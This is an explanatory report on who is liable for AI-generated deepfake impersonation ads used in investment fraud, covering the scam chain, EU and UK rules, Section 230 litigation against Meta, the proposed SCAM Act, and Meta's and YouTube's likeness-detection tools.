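# Platform liability and takedown rules for AI-generated impersonation of real people in advertising and fraud

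## How impersonation ads work and who could stop them

An impersonation ad is a paid advertisement that uses a real person's face, voice or name without consent, usually to sell a fraudulent investment or product. Many such ads now use synthetic or altered video, images or audio that make a real person appear to say or do something they did not. This is called AI impersonation, and the common word for it is "deepfake". The ads run on social networks, video sites and search engines, whose operators (the "platforms") check the ads, decide who sees them and collect the advertiser's money.

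Fraud is a crime, but the people behind impersonation ads often work from another country under false names, and the police seldom reach them. Legislators have therefore turned to the companies whose services fraudsters need, but disagree about what duties those companies have and to whom. According to Ofcom's *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation* (2026), a set of draft rules from the UK communications regulator, between 181,000 and 202,000 people in the UK lose money every year after engaging with fraudulent ads of all kinds, including those that don't impersonate anyone. In the EU, millions of scam ads on Facebook and Instagram have been shown billions of times, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

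### From the copied face to the bank transfer

In an invented case, Anna Reid presents a consumer programme on British television, and a fraudster abroad wants her viewers to put money into a trading scheme that does not exist. The fraudster downloads clips of the programme and, without Reid's knowledge, uses an AI tool to generate a video in which she recommends the scheme. This takes little time or money. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining deepfake* that a well-known fake of Barack Obama took about 56 hours to process in 2018, while comparable video now takes minutes on a consumer graphics card. Ofcom cites one safety technology firm's estimate that the price of cloning a voice fell from more than $10,000 to a few dollars within a year. The tool's maker could block it from imitating a recognisable person without proof of consent, but that would not stop a fraudster who runs freely available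 software at home.

Next the fraudster needs an advertiser account, which gives the platform its first information about the customer: a name, a payment method, and the account's age and past conduct. The platform could also demand an identity document or, for a financial product, proof of a licence. Under Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards*, the general rules for ads on Facebook and Instagram, the company may ask for extra verification when an advertiser behaves suspiciously or works in a category that scammers favour. Fraudsters get around such checks by hijacking a genuine business's account, sometimes spending on its card, or by buying or renting an account that has already passed. Meta sent cease-and-desist letters to eight former marketing partners over services that included renting out trusted accounts (Meta, 2026).

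A few advertisers may also buy much of the scam advertising. Ofcom cites a study by the security company Gen Digital, which looked at 14.5 million ads on Meta's services in the EU and UK over 23 days and traced 56% of the scam ads to ten advertisers. Banning those advertisers may not stop them, since Ofcom also describes how banned fraudsters return through new or spare accounts.

The fraudster now uploads the video, picks an audience (British homeowners over 55, say) and submits the ad. Meta's review is mainly automated and usually ends within 24 hours. It starts before the ad runs, so Meta can examine the fake before the public sees it. The review may cover the images, video, text and targeting, as well as the page behind the link. But Meta cannot tell from the video alone whether Reid agreed to appear. Many legitimate ads feature celebrities, and legitimate advertisers use AI too, so even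 a perfect deepfake detector would not settle the question. As a partial solution, Meta checks for the faces of more than 500,000 public figures whose images scammers use repeatedly. A presenter with a modest following may not be among them.

Fraudsters can also use cloaking, in which the linked website shows a harmless page to the platform's review system and a different one to real users. Some advertisers change the picture or text after the ad is approved. Platforms can counter both tricks by checking again once the ad is live, and Meta reserves the right to do so.

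Once approved, the ad enters an auction. Each time a user opens an app or loads a page, software decides within moments which ad to show, and the highest bid does not always win. Google ranks ads by bid, campaign goals and a quality score, according to its *About the Display Network ad auction*. Meta's score combines the bid, the estimated chance that that user will act, and the quality of the ad, according to The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram*.

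A simplified example shows how an ad with Reid's double can beat a real bank's. It ignores quality and multiplies each bid by the estimated chance that a given user signs up. The bank bids £10 for a sign-up, and the software puts the chance at 0.5%, so the bank's ad is worth 5p. The fraudster bids only £4, but a trusted face raises the chance to 2%, so the fake is worth 8p and wins.

At this point, the platform knows more than anyone else in the chain. It holds the account, the video, the audience data and any complaints, and it could refuse the ad or show it to fewer people until someone has checked the advertiser. Scams make users and honest advertisers trust the platform less, but Ofcom reasons that fewer fraudulent ads generally mean fewer ads and less revenue, while users bear the losses. According to The Next Web's *Meta projected $16 billion in scam ad revenue* (2026), Meta projected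 in its own documents that about $16 billion of its 2024 revenue would come from such advertising.

Platforms that sell ad space through outside companies know much less about the ads they show than platforms that sell it directly. The advertiser registers with one intermediary and another picks the winning bid, so the platform may not know who is advertising or what the ad contains. It can still choose its intermediaries and give them lists of advertisers and types of ad to block. Ofcom expects most of the large services under its rules to have substantial control over the ads they show.

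Peter, a retired driver with some savings, sees the video and clicks. He lands on an imitation of a newspaper's website with a form for his name and phone number. Specialist marketers often run both the ad and the page. *Celebrities Voice Anger And Frustration Over Online Scam Ads That Target Fans* (Stocks, Mannering and colleagues, 2025) describes how these marketers pass on victims' details and earn a fee for each one who deposits money. The article is part of "Scam Empire", an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, Swedish Television and 30 other media partners into leaked files from two groups of call centres. Qurium (2025), a digital security organisation that worked on the files, found that one of the groups paid its marketers at least $11 million in twelve months and that 7% of the people who signed up became paying victims.

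The company that hosts the fake newspaper page could take it offline. The platform could block the page's web address in every ad at once and warn its competitors, as Meta reports doing with the advertisers it sued in February 2026. Under UK law, a page one click away from an ad counts as part of the ad on a search engine, but on a social network it is only information that the platform may need to take into account.

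Then an agent phones Peter, and the platform is no longer involved unless the conversation moves to a messaging service it owns. In Ofcom's survey, 24% of people who had interacted with a suspicious ad reported that a scammer contacted them afterwards, most often by email and next most often by phone. Telephone and internet-calling companies carry these conversations and could cut off a number that generates complaints. Qurium's *THE MILKING* describes how a call-centre agent persuades the victim to install a remote-access program, supposedly to help with a complicated trading site, and watches as the victim moves between the site, an email account and an online bank. A colleague known as the "whisperer" gives the agent lines to repeat word for word.

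Peter makes the transfer himself. His bank can see the amount, the recipient and whether the payment is unusual for him, but not the ad. It could warn him, delay the payment, refuse it or repay him later. Scammers also prepare for the banks' checks. According to an account of the investigation on the European Press Prize website, one firm supplied fake invoices, shell companies and ready-made bank accounts. The platform can identify the advertiser's account and the bank can identify the account that received the money, but neither can connect the two alone. The European Commission therefore suggested, among other steps, that Meta exchange warning signals with banks.

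### The person copied and the person defrauded

Reid and Peter have suffered different wrongs. Stocks and colleagues describe two real people in the same positions. Fake articles and a fake video showed Ben Fogle, a British television presenter, endorsing cryptocurrency investments. His lawyers searched for the material but could not find it, because the fraudsters had aimed it at selected users. Facebook removed the fake articles after a legal letter, but they soon reappeared. Fogle's mother believed them. "Mark", a pseudonym, saw the video and lost at least £25,000. He had planned to turn his grandfather's legacy into a deposit on a house.

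Fogle lost control of his face and some of his reputation. He mostly wants the ad removed, and the laws that help a person in his position concern likeness, defamation, privacy and personal data. Mark needs his money back, so he depends on fraud law, consumer protection and the rules on when banks must refund a payment. Taking the ad down a week later does not help him. He also may not discover the fraud in time. In Ofcom's research, 21% of users took between a few days and more than a month to realise that an ad they had engaged with was fraudulent.

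An ad can also harm only one of them. If a company uses Reid's copied face to sell vitamins that are exactly as described, she has a complaint but the buyers may not. The UK's duties on fraudulent advertising would not apply, since they cover only ads that amount to specified fraud or financial offences. If the fraudster instead invents a professor, Peter loses just as much, though no real person's likeness has been copied.

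A successful claim by the person impersonated may not help the people defrauded. Martin Lewis, a British financial journalist, sued Facebook over ads that used his identity and settled when the company offered £3 million to charity and a tool for reporting scam ads. His website, Money Saving Expert, later told Ofcom that victims had reported losing more than £20 million to ads impersonating him in 2022 to 2023.

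### Paid ads, posts, profiles and private messages

Fraudsters can reach people without buying an ad by publishing the fake video as an ordinary post, setting up a profile in the copied person's name, or calling or messaging people directly. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) distinguishes false endorsements by public figures from impersonation of a victim's own friends or relatives, who appear to be in danger and need money. The second kind of fraud usually happens through private calls or messages, which no platform reviews first.

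Paid ads are central to the dispute over platform liability because platforms review them, rank them and take payment for them. Platforms also rank ordinary posts, but no contract governs their placement. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 builds on this difference by treating an ad as paid if the platform receives something in return for it and systems agreed in the contract determine where it appears. How much control the platform has over placement also helps determine how much Ofcom can expect of it.

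The line between paid ads and user content is not always clear. A user can write an ordinary post and then pay to "boost" it to strangers, and under Ofcom's approach the platform must make the initial decision about whether it is still user content. That decision determines which rules apply. Ofcom's codes on illegal posts have been in force since March 2025, while its codes on paid ads are still drafts. Users also have trouble telling the two apart. When Ofcom showed people six examples and asked which were paid ads, 3% got all six right.

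Many scams cross several channels, which makes statistics on them hard to interpret. The consumer group Which? cites bank data showing that more than half of the bank transfer scams recorded in 2023 began on Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp. That total includes posts, marketplace listings and private messages as well as ads, so it is a poor measure of ads alone.

### The legal tools

Some laws give platforms immunity from lawsuits over what other people publish on them. In the United States, Section 230, a 1996 federal statute still in force, bars most claims that treat a platform as the publisher of someone else's content. The EU's hosting exemption protects a service that stores users' content only until the service knows that the content is illegal and fails to act. The exemption is now part of the Digital Services Act, the EU law on platforms' duties, which has applied in full since February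 2024.

Notice and takedown turns that condition into a procedure in which the platform must remove content once someone has told it that the content is unlawful. The person who complains still has to find the ad, which was Fogle's difficulty. A stay-down duty also requires the platform to keep copies of removed content from reappearing. This requires automatic matching, which a fraudster can try to defeat by re-editing the video.

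Advertiser verification applies earlier, requiring advertisers to pass an identity or licence check before the platform shows their ads. It is "universal" when it covers all advertisers. Labelling rules require people who make or publish synthetic media to mark it as synthetic. Fraudsters, unlike honest advertisers, have good reason not to comply, so the effect of labelling on fraud depends largely on whether the AI tool or the platform adds the mark.

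A regulator can judge whether a platform's systems as a whole are good enough and fine the company if they are not. Under the Digital Services Act, fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The Online Safety Act gives Ofcom a similar role in the UK, where the largest services must use proportionate systems to prevent fraudulent ads, shorten the time they stay up and take them down swiftly on learning of them. Ofcom published its draft codes on how to do this on 10 July 2026, closed the consultation on 2 October and plans to issue its decisions by mid-2027. Regulatory fines do not compensate either victim.

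Loss-sharing makes companies along the chain bear part or all of what Peter lost. One form is the recourse claim, in which a bank that has refunded a victim recovers the money from another company, here the platform. For Reid, the corresponding tool is a likeness right, the legal right to control how others use her face, voice or name. She can enforce it without showing that anyone lost money.

### Seven views of who should answer

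Most countries use several of these tools at once, but they disagree about which one to rely on most. Seven views have emerged, each strongest in a particular jurisdiction.

| View | Where it is strongest | Main rule and its status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should be liable only after notice | EU | Hosting exemption in the Digital Services Act, in force |
| Platforms' own rules are the best defence | United States (federal law) | Section 230, in force since 1996 |
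| A platform which ranks ads answers for them | United States (courts) | Lawsuits over scam ads, which test the limits of Section 230 |
| Regulators should supervise platforms' systems | EU, with the UK following | Digital Services Act, in force; UK codes on fraudulent ads in draft |
| Platforms should share victims' losses | EU and Australia | Payment Services Regulation, close to final adoption; Scams Prevention Framework, enacted in 2025 |
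| Synthetic media should be labelled and its users identified | China | Labelling rules, in force since September 2025 |
| The person copied should control the copy | US states | Likeness statutes in force in some states, including Tennessee since July 2024 |

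## The view that platforms should be liable only after notice

On this view, the fraudster should be held responsible for an impersonation ad, and the platform should be liable only if it learns that the ad is unlawful and leaves it up. The EU has written this rule into law. US federal law starts from similar reasoning but usually protects a platform even when it knew about the fraud.

### The argument for waiting

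A platform that lets anyone buy an ad will always carry some fraudulent ones. The American law professor Eric Goldman, in *Court Fetishizes Facebook’s TOS Statement That It Takes “Appropriate” Content Moderation Actions*, warns that broad liability could make Facebook pay for all of them. Meta told a federal appeals court in September 2026 that its terms do not promise the "impossible task" of keeping users from ever seeing misleading content, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*.

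A hypothetical platform receives a million new ads a day, of which 10,000 are scams. Its software catches 95% of the scams and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ads. It stops 9,500 scams, misses 500 and blocks 19,800 honest ads, about two for every scam it stops. A stricter filter would catch more scams but block more honest ads.

Fear of lawsuits also gives platforms a reason to remove lawful speech. The leading US case on this point, *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), was about impersonation. An anonymous user posted fake ads for T-shirts with offensive slogans about the Oklahoma City bombing and gave Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran received death threats, complained to America Online and later sued it for acting too slowly. The appeals court ruled against him, reasoning that a company liable once someone complains will remove whatever people complain about, because it can be sued only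 for keeping a post up.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, worries about the cost of the lawsuits themselves. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Meta could not immediately appeal a ruling that denied it immunity. The case was about harmful social media design, but EFF warns in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) that smaller services, which lack Meta's resources, will face the same rule. The companies can still appeal once the trial court has finished, according to *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that supported the plaintiffs.

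Finally, supporters point out that the fraudster chose the victim's face and wrote the lie. But this leaves Peter, the retired driver, with nobody to sue if the fraudster lives abroad under a false name.

These arguments are stronger for ordinary posts than for paid ads. Meta already reviews ads before they run, and a platform that wrongly blocks an ad loses a sale, so it has a reason not to remove too much. *Zeran* also counts against notice and takedown, because the court expected platforms to remove too much once notice made them liable. The US accepted that argument, while the EU chose notice and takedown and added safeguards.

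### The EU rule

Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, which is in force, exempts platforms from liability for content they host. A platform can lose the exemption if it actually knows that content is illegal or, when a victim claims damages, if it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. It keeps the exemption if it then acts "expeditiously" to remove the content or block access to it. Article 8, also in force, bars governments from requiring platforms to monitor everything they store or to search actively for illegal activity. Under these two articles, a platform generally has no duty to look for the fake video of the presenter Anna Reid.

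Article 16 requires platforms to let anyone report content electronically. The report should explain why the content is illegal and give its exact location, along with the sender's name, email address and a statement of good faith. A report counts as giving the platform knowledge only if a diligent platform could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A video of Reid promoting a non-existent scheme should meet that test once she confirms that she never made it, but she has to find the ad before she can report it.

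Article 22 creates "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports platforms must handle first. National regulators grant the status to bodies that show expertise, accuracy and independence from the platforms. Reid cannot obtain the status as an individual, but a consumer group or a financial regulator could report the ad for her.

The act does not define "expeditiously". Its preamble mentions a voluntary 2016 code under which platforms aimed to review most hate speech reports within 24 hours, and adds that other content may need more or less time. A separate regulation gives platforms one hour to remove terrorist content after an official order. Neither deadline covers scam ads, so a court has to decide in each case how quickly a diligent platform would have acted.

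The ban on general monitoring does not rule out every stay-down duty. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that a national court may order a platform to remove identical copies of a post the court has found unlawful. The order may also cover versions with essentially the same message, as long as the platform doesn't have to make its own legal assessment of each one. This could help against a fraudster who re-edits a video slightly, but only after someone has won a court order.

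The exemption also depends on the platform's neutrality. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the same court held that a marketplace can lose the exemption by helping sellers optimise or promote their offers. It is disputed whether a platform that ranks ads for payment also loses it, and courts in Warsaw and Frankfurt have issued relevant judgments.

### Section 230

Platforms get their Section 230 immunity from paragraph (c)(1). Meta sets out the usual test in its *Defendant’s Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a brief against the Consumer Federation of America, a consumer group. Under this test, the court dismisses a claim if the defendant runs an online service, someone else provided the content, and the claim treats the defendant as the publisher of that content.

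In *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019), which Meta cites, a federal appeals court held that notifying a company of unlawful content does not make that content the company's own speech. A US platform can therefore leave up an ad it knows is fraudulent and still have a defence.

Section 230(c)(2) protects a service that removes material in good faith because it finds the material objectionable. Meta therefore faces little risk of liability to the advertiser if it takes down a suspicious ad. Under (c)(1), it also faces little risk of liability to the victim if it leaves the ad up.

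The main limit is the "material contribution" test, under which a company loses protection if it helped create or develop the content in a way that contributed to what makes it unlawful. Showing Reid's fake video to homeowners over 55 is publishing, but writing its false promise of high returns would be a material contribution. Most of the lawsuits against Meta depend on whether its advertising tools are closer to publishing or to material contribution.

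### When Meta's tools help to make the ad

Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, sued Meta over Facebook ads that showed him promoting fake investments. In June 2024 Judge Casey Pitts refused to dismiss the case. According to Claims Journal (2024), Pitts let Forrest try to prove that Meta was negligent and had itself misappropriated his name and likeness, because Forrest claimed that Meta earned more from ads with his face in them. Pitts left the Section 230 question open because Forrest alleged that Meta's software helps determine what the finished ads look like.

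The case is still running. Meta admitted that it would need several years to produce data on how fraudsters used its tools to create the ads. Cyber Daily's *Get Zucked! Meta sanctioned over ‘gross negligence’ in Andrew Forrest scam case* (2026) reports that a judge sanctioned the company in August 2026 for "gross negligence" in failing to preserve evidence.

*Bouck v. Meta* involved AI more directly. Ads on Facebook and Instagram led investors to WhatsApp groups, where scammers persuaded them to buy nearly worthless shares in a Chinese education company. The investors counted at least 86 versions of ads featuring Savita Subramanian, a well-known market strategist at Bank of America. They alleged that the scammers had used three Meta tools. Flexible Format chooses images and layouts, Dynamic Creative recombines the advertiser's material, and Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to write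 text and alter images.

On 24 March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to grant Meta Section 230 immunity. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reprints much of the ruling. Seeborg relied partly on an experiment in which a Reuters reporter asked Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool for an ad about earning 10% a week. The tool added lines, including a promise of "steady weekly income with our proven system". Seeborg wrote that scammers may have supplied the inspiration, but such language was "still the creation of Meta".

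Seeborg also rejected Meta's argument that it did not know what the ads contained because software had reviewed them. He thought some ads were so absurd that a jury could infer actual knowledge if they had passed Meta's review. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, criticises this part of the ruling as superficial because it does not explain when a company "knows" what its software has processed. A rule that treats automated review as knowledge would make platforms liable for much of what they screen and miss.

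In the *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026), lawyers at the firm Katten criticize the ruling on authorship. They argue that an AI tool is neutral because its output depends on the user's request and it works the same way for honest and dishonest advertisers. They also warn about the word "creation", because the creator of a false ad can be liable without knowing that it is false, while someone who helps another person break the law is usually liable only if they knew about it.

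Seeborg still dismissed the investors' case on 11 June 2026 under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act, a federal law that bars most state-law class actions over false statements connected with the sale of listed securities. The law applied because the investors had argued that Meta helped to write the false statements. A second judge dismissed two similar suits on 17 July for the same reason. Those investors had lost nearly $30 million, according to Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*.

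*Bouck* is therefore weak authority for the claim that Section 230 does not cover AI-generated ads. One trial judge reached that conclusion while assuming the investors' allegations were true, and other courts need not follow him. His reasoning also would not help Reid or Peter if the fraudster made the video without Meta's tools and Meta only showed it.

When a deepfake is made with another company's AI tool, some scholars would hold that company liable instead of the platform. *Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026) accepts that Section 230 protects platforms and proposes product liability for AI companies, mainly for sexual deepfakes. In *Bouck*, the platform and the toolmaker were the same company.

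### When Meta only spreads the ad

Seeborg ruled the other way on the same day in *Suddeth v. Meta*. John Suddeth, an investment professional in Florida, and other advisers sued because scammers had used their identities to promote shares. They alleged that Meta had amplified the ads, but not that it had helped make them. Seeborg reasoned that Meta's targeting tools were neutral and that the scammers alone had chosen to use the advisers' likenesses (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend*, 2026).

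The advisers also relied on an exception in Section 230 for intellectual property. Seeborg rejected this because, in the Ninth Circuit, the exception covers only established federal rights such as copyright and trademarks, not state likeness rights. Another appeals court, the Third Circuit, decided the opposite in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), which a television newscaster brought after a dating ad used her photograph. Someone in Reid's position could therefore win or lose on this point depending on where she sued.

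Seeborg allowed the advisers to amend their complaint, and Meta asked him on 21 May to dismiss the new version. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill a fake-investment-ad lawsuit* that the advisers had by then dropped their claims about the ads and conceded that the impersonation took place only in encrypted WhatsApp chats. Meta called the concession "fatal". Seeborg called Meta's arguments "very compelling" at a later hearing but had not yet ruled, according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*. If he dismisses the case, the decision will offer little guidance on paid ads.

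A federal judge in Baltimore ruled for Meta in October 2025 in *Glazer v. Meta*, a class action over scammers who advertised houses they did not own (MediaPost, *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads*).

### When Meta has made a promise

The plaintiffs in *Calise v. Meta* try to avoid Section 230 by relying on contract. They are Facebook users who lost money on goods they saw advertised, so the case involves scam ads but not impersonation. According to Goldman's *Ninth Circuit Does More Damage to Section 230*, they allege that Meta courted Chinese advertisers, knowing that 30% of them broke its rules, and told its staff to ignore violations.

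In June 2024 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of most of the claims but revived those for breach of contract. The court held that if Meta had promised to "take appropriate action" against scam ads, a claim based on that promise did not treat Meta as a publisher (Stieber, 2024). The trial judge let the contract claims proceed in September 2025 and authorised an early appeal in January 2026. That appeal is now before the Ninth Circuit.

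Trial judges disagree about whether Meta's terms contain such a promise. The judge in *Calise* found that Meta had plausibly made and broken one, while Judge Seeborg found in both *Bouck* and *Suddeth* that the terms were only aspirational. Even if users win, this route may be narrow because a platform can weaken such claims by rewording its terms. Meta notes in its brief against the Consumer Federation that its terms provide only that it "may" take appropriate action.

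In its suit, the Consumer Federation accuses Meta of misleading people in Washington, D.C. about its efforts against scams. Meta argues that a court could test its statements only by judging which ads it removed, and that Section 230 forbids this. It also argues that its users agreed to sue only in California. The Federation replied in July 2026 that the law does not grant "sweeping immunity," as MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026) reports.

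### Governments and crypto investors

Three governments have also sued Meta over scam ads. They include the US Virgin Islands, whose attorney general sued in December 2025 and accused Meta of deliberately profiting from scams and failing to protect children (Reuters, *Meta is sued by US Virgin Islands over ads for scams*, 2025). Santa Clara County, California, sued in May 2026.

On 22 October 2026 Rhode Island became the first state to sue Meta over fraudulent ads. It alleges that Meta helped to create, refine and target these ads, including impersonation scams, while assuring the public that it was fighting them. It also alleges that Meta knew it was showing users an estimated 15 billion ads a day with clear signs of fraud (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, 2026). The state wants penalties, refunds for consumers and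 a court order requiring Meta to change its practices. Meta calls the suit "unfounded" and says it has removed more than 159 million scam ads (Horwitz and Paul, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*, 2026).

Section 230 also overrides conflicting state laws, so governments are not automatically exempt from it. But they can sue in a different court, as Rhode Island did by filing in its own state court, which does not have to follow the Ninth Circuit. The highest court in Massachusetts has denied Meta Section 230 protection in a case about Instagram's allegedly addictive design, according to B360's *US judge rules Meta hid evidence in Australian tycoon fake ad case*. That case was not about ads, however, and the three scam-ad suits are still at an early stage.

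In early September 2026 three users sued Meta in federal court in San Francisco. MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams* (2026) describes how ads led them to WhatsApp groups, where scammers directed them to send money or cryptocurrency to digital wallets and then blocked withdrawals. Like the investors in *Bouck*, they allege that Meta helped create the ads. The securities law that ended *Bouck* may not apply to them, since they did not buy listed shares. Levine's *Meta Crypto Scam Ads Class Action Lawsuit* (2026) reports that no court had certified the case as a class action by 4 October.

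### A bill to remove the protection from scam ads

Congress could settle the question by changing the law. Senators Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, and Bernie Moreno, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Safeguarding Consumers from Advertising Misconduct Act* (2026), or SCAM Act, on 4 February 2026. Representatives Dan Meuser and Lou Correa introduced a House version eight days later (Rep. Dan Meuser's office, 2026). The Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee, and Digital Policy Alert's database entry *Safeguarding Consumers from Advertising Misconduct Act (SCAM Act)* (2026) lists it as under deliberation.

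The bill would make it illegal for a platform to show a fraudulent paid ad if it failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Those steps include verifying every advertiser's legal name, location and government identification, and running a programme to detect impersonation. After a report, the platform would have 72 hours to investigate and another 24 to remove an ad that broke the rules, so the ad could stay up for four days after a victim reported it. The only existing federal takedown rule written for deepfakes, in the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, covers intimate images.

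Section 230(c)(1) would no longer apply to violations, but (c)(2) would still protect platforms that remove ads in good faith. Victims could sue for their losses and receive up to three times that amount for knowing or wilful violations. The Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer protection agency) and state attorneys general could also sue. A platform would have some protection if it was actively enforcing a detection programme that the Commission had approved.

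This answers part of the argument for waiting, since a platform would be liable for failing to take reasonable steps, not for every scam it missed. But the bill covers only services that mainly provide a forum for user-generated content, which would probably leave out ads on search engines. It is also limited to deception likely to cause consumers financial harm, so Reid would have no claim under it against a company that used her face to sell vitamins that were exactly as described.

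## The view that platforms' own rules are the best defence

Section 230 leaves platforms in the United States largely free to write and enforce their own rules on ads. Supporters of this arrangement argue that the companies are better placed than any court or regulator to stop impersonation ads. As private terms, company rules can apply in every country where the platform sells ads, but the company can rewrite them at will, and US judges disagree about whether users can hold Meta to its rules.

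### Why the companies trust their own systems

Platforms can spot a fraud while scammers are still preparing it. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes how the company disabled more than 575,000 mostly dormant Facebook accounts. Meta believes someone in Pakistan mass-produced them so that they would look old and genuine by the time a scammer needed them. The accounts had posted little or nothing, so users had almost nothing to report. Meta found them partly through registration data, which outsiders cannot see, and partly because software had given them Hindi names that a native speaker would be very unlikely to use.

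However, outsiders sometimes spot the fraud first. Meta uncovered one network by following up ad accounts that a partner in its information-sharing programme had flagged. It removed more than 10,000 accounts and other assets behind the network's ads, which were about government benefits and aimed at people over 50.

Companies can also change their rules faster than legislatures can change the law. When scammers began using AI to fake celebrity endorsements, Google rewrote its ad policy in March 2024. Ofcom is still drafting its codes on paid ads three years after the Online Safety Act. But companies may not act quickly. The European Commission preliminarily found on 3 December 2026 that the risk of scam ads had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual risk assessments. Meta rejects the finding.

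The companies also say it is in their own interest to act, because scams drive away users and honest advertisers. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that neither group wants scam ads "and we don't want it either" (Horwitz and Tham). That incentive has limits, since internal documents described by Fortune (2025) show that Meta capped the revenue it was willing to lose by cracking down on suspicious advertisers.

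Platforms also object to laws that require one particular tool. Stone called advertiser verification "not a silver bullet" and said that it works best alongside "higher-impact tools", according to a Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management, an insurance trade magazine. Scammers can get around verification by using hijacked or rented accounts, which supports his point, but documents from the same investigation show that Meta's staff expected universal verification to reduce scams.

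### What the rules ban

Google's rule, which also covers the ads it sells on YouTube, forbids advertisers to obtain money or information by impersonating a public figure, brand or organisation, or by falsely implying its endorsement. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz reports that Google permanently suspended more than 700,000 advertiser accounts under this rule in 2024. An advertiser who falsely implies Anna Reid's endorsement breaks the rule whether the ad splices old clips of her or uses an AI-generated fake, and disclosing the use of AI does not exempt the ad.

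Meta bans "celeb bait", its term for ads that use a public figure's image to draw people into scams. It removes the ads and the pages or profiles behind them. Meta acts under this rule only if it decides the ad is a scam, so the rule would not help Reid against the company selling genuine vitamins.

Banned fraudsters could easily return to Meta. In late 2025, a customer could buy most ads on Meta with an ordinary user account. Opening one took only an email address or phone number, plus a name and birthdate that Meta did not necessarily check.

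### How Meta matches faces

Meta began testing facial recognition against celeb bait in October 2024 and extended it to the UK and the EU in March 2025, according to its announcement *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams* (2024, later updated). In the UK and the EU, public figures have to opt in. In the countries where testing began, Meta enrolled them, notified them and let them opt out.

If Reid opts in, Meta's software turns the photos on her Facebook and Instagram profiles into an "embedding", a numerical representation of her face. The fraudster's fake video first goes through Meta's usual automated review. If that review flags the ad as a suspected scam and the ad shows a public figure at risk of impersonation, the system compares the face in the ad with Reid's embedding. A match does not prove fraud, so Meta then checks whether the ad is a scam and blocks it if it is.

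The system compares faces only in ads that the first review flags as suspicious, so it can miss others. It also needs usable photos of Reid, and it cannot catch a cloned voice played over pictures of someone else. Even so, facial recognition more than doubled the number of celeb-bait ads that Meta detected and removed in its tests.

People who enrol give up the most privacy. Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to protect you from scams* explains that the company keeps each embedding for 12 months and then makes a new one from the same photo. It deletes the embedding if the person withdraws, and it immediately deletes facial data taken from an ad, whether or not the face matched.

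Scammers have adapted, and Meta reports that they now pose less often as global celebrities and more often as doctors, soldiers, aid workers and financial advisers, whose identities victims find harder to check and who may not be on Meta's list.

### How YouTube looks for copied faces

YouTube's likeness detection leaves more of the work to the person whose likeness is copied. The company first offered it to creators who earn money on the site. In *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists*, YouTube announced a pilot for officials, political candidates and reporters. Android Authority later reported that YouTube would open the tool to all eligible users over 18.

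To enrol, Reid would need a YouTube channel, a government ID and a short video of her face. The check can take up to five days, according to YouTube's help page. The software builds a template of her face from that video and others on her channel. It then searches each new upload once for matching faces and lists possible fakes for her to review. She can ask for a listed video to be removed on privacy or copyright grounds, or leave it up.

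YouTube does not promise to remove the AI likenesses that people report, because it protects parody and satire. Since August 2026, a likeness claim can also block a video. The uploader can dispute the claim on four grounds. The uploader does not receive a strike, which is YouTube's penalty for breaking its rules (Rijo, 2026, *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*).

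The help page warns that the tool may miss a fake or flag genuine footage of Reid, which she cannot have removed under the privacy rules. The tool also ignores videos uploaded before she enrolled. It compared only faces until September 2026, when YouTube added voice matching to make matches more accurate (Macdonald, 2026, *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*). On 4 December, YouTube announced that it could also detect AI imitations of singing voices (Diab, 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*).

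The software has to scan the faces of everyone in a video, including children, to find Reid. YouTube says it discards the scans of people who have not enrolled. It keeps Reid's name and face template for up to three years after she last signs in, unless she leaves the programme.

The tool is more useful to a creator who wants to control her image than to a fraud victim. The help page describes a search of uploaded videos but no separate procedure for ads. If Reid takes three days to open her list, a fake she could have challenged may already have reached Peter.

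### What the companies report

In its *2025 Ads Safety Report*, Google says it blocked or removed 8.3 billion ads that year and suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts. Of these, 602 million ads and 4 million accounts were linked to scams. Google reports that it stopped more than 99% of the 8.3 billion ads before anyone saw them, but this percentage leaves out the ads it never caught.

Google also reports that it acted on four times as many user reports as in 2024. It does not say how many it received, so the increase could reflect better handling, more scams or both. The company cut wrongful suspensions of advertisers by 80%, though PPC Land, a trade publication, notes that total suspensions fell in the same year.

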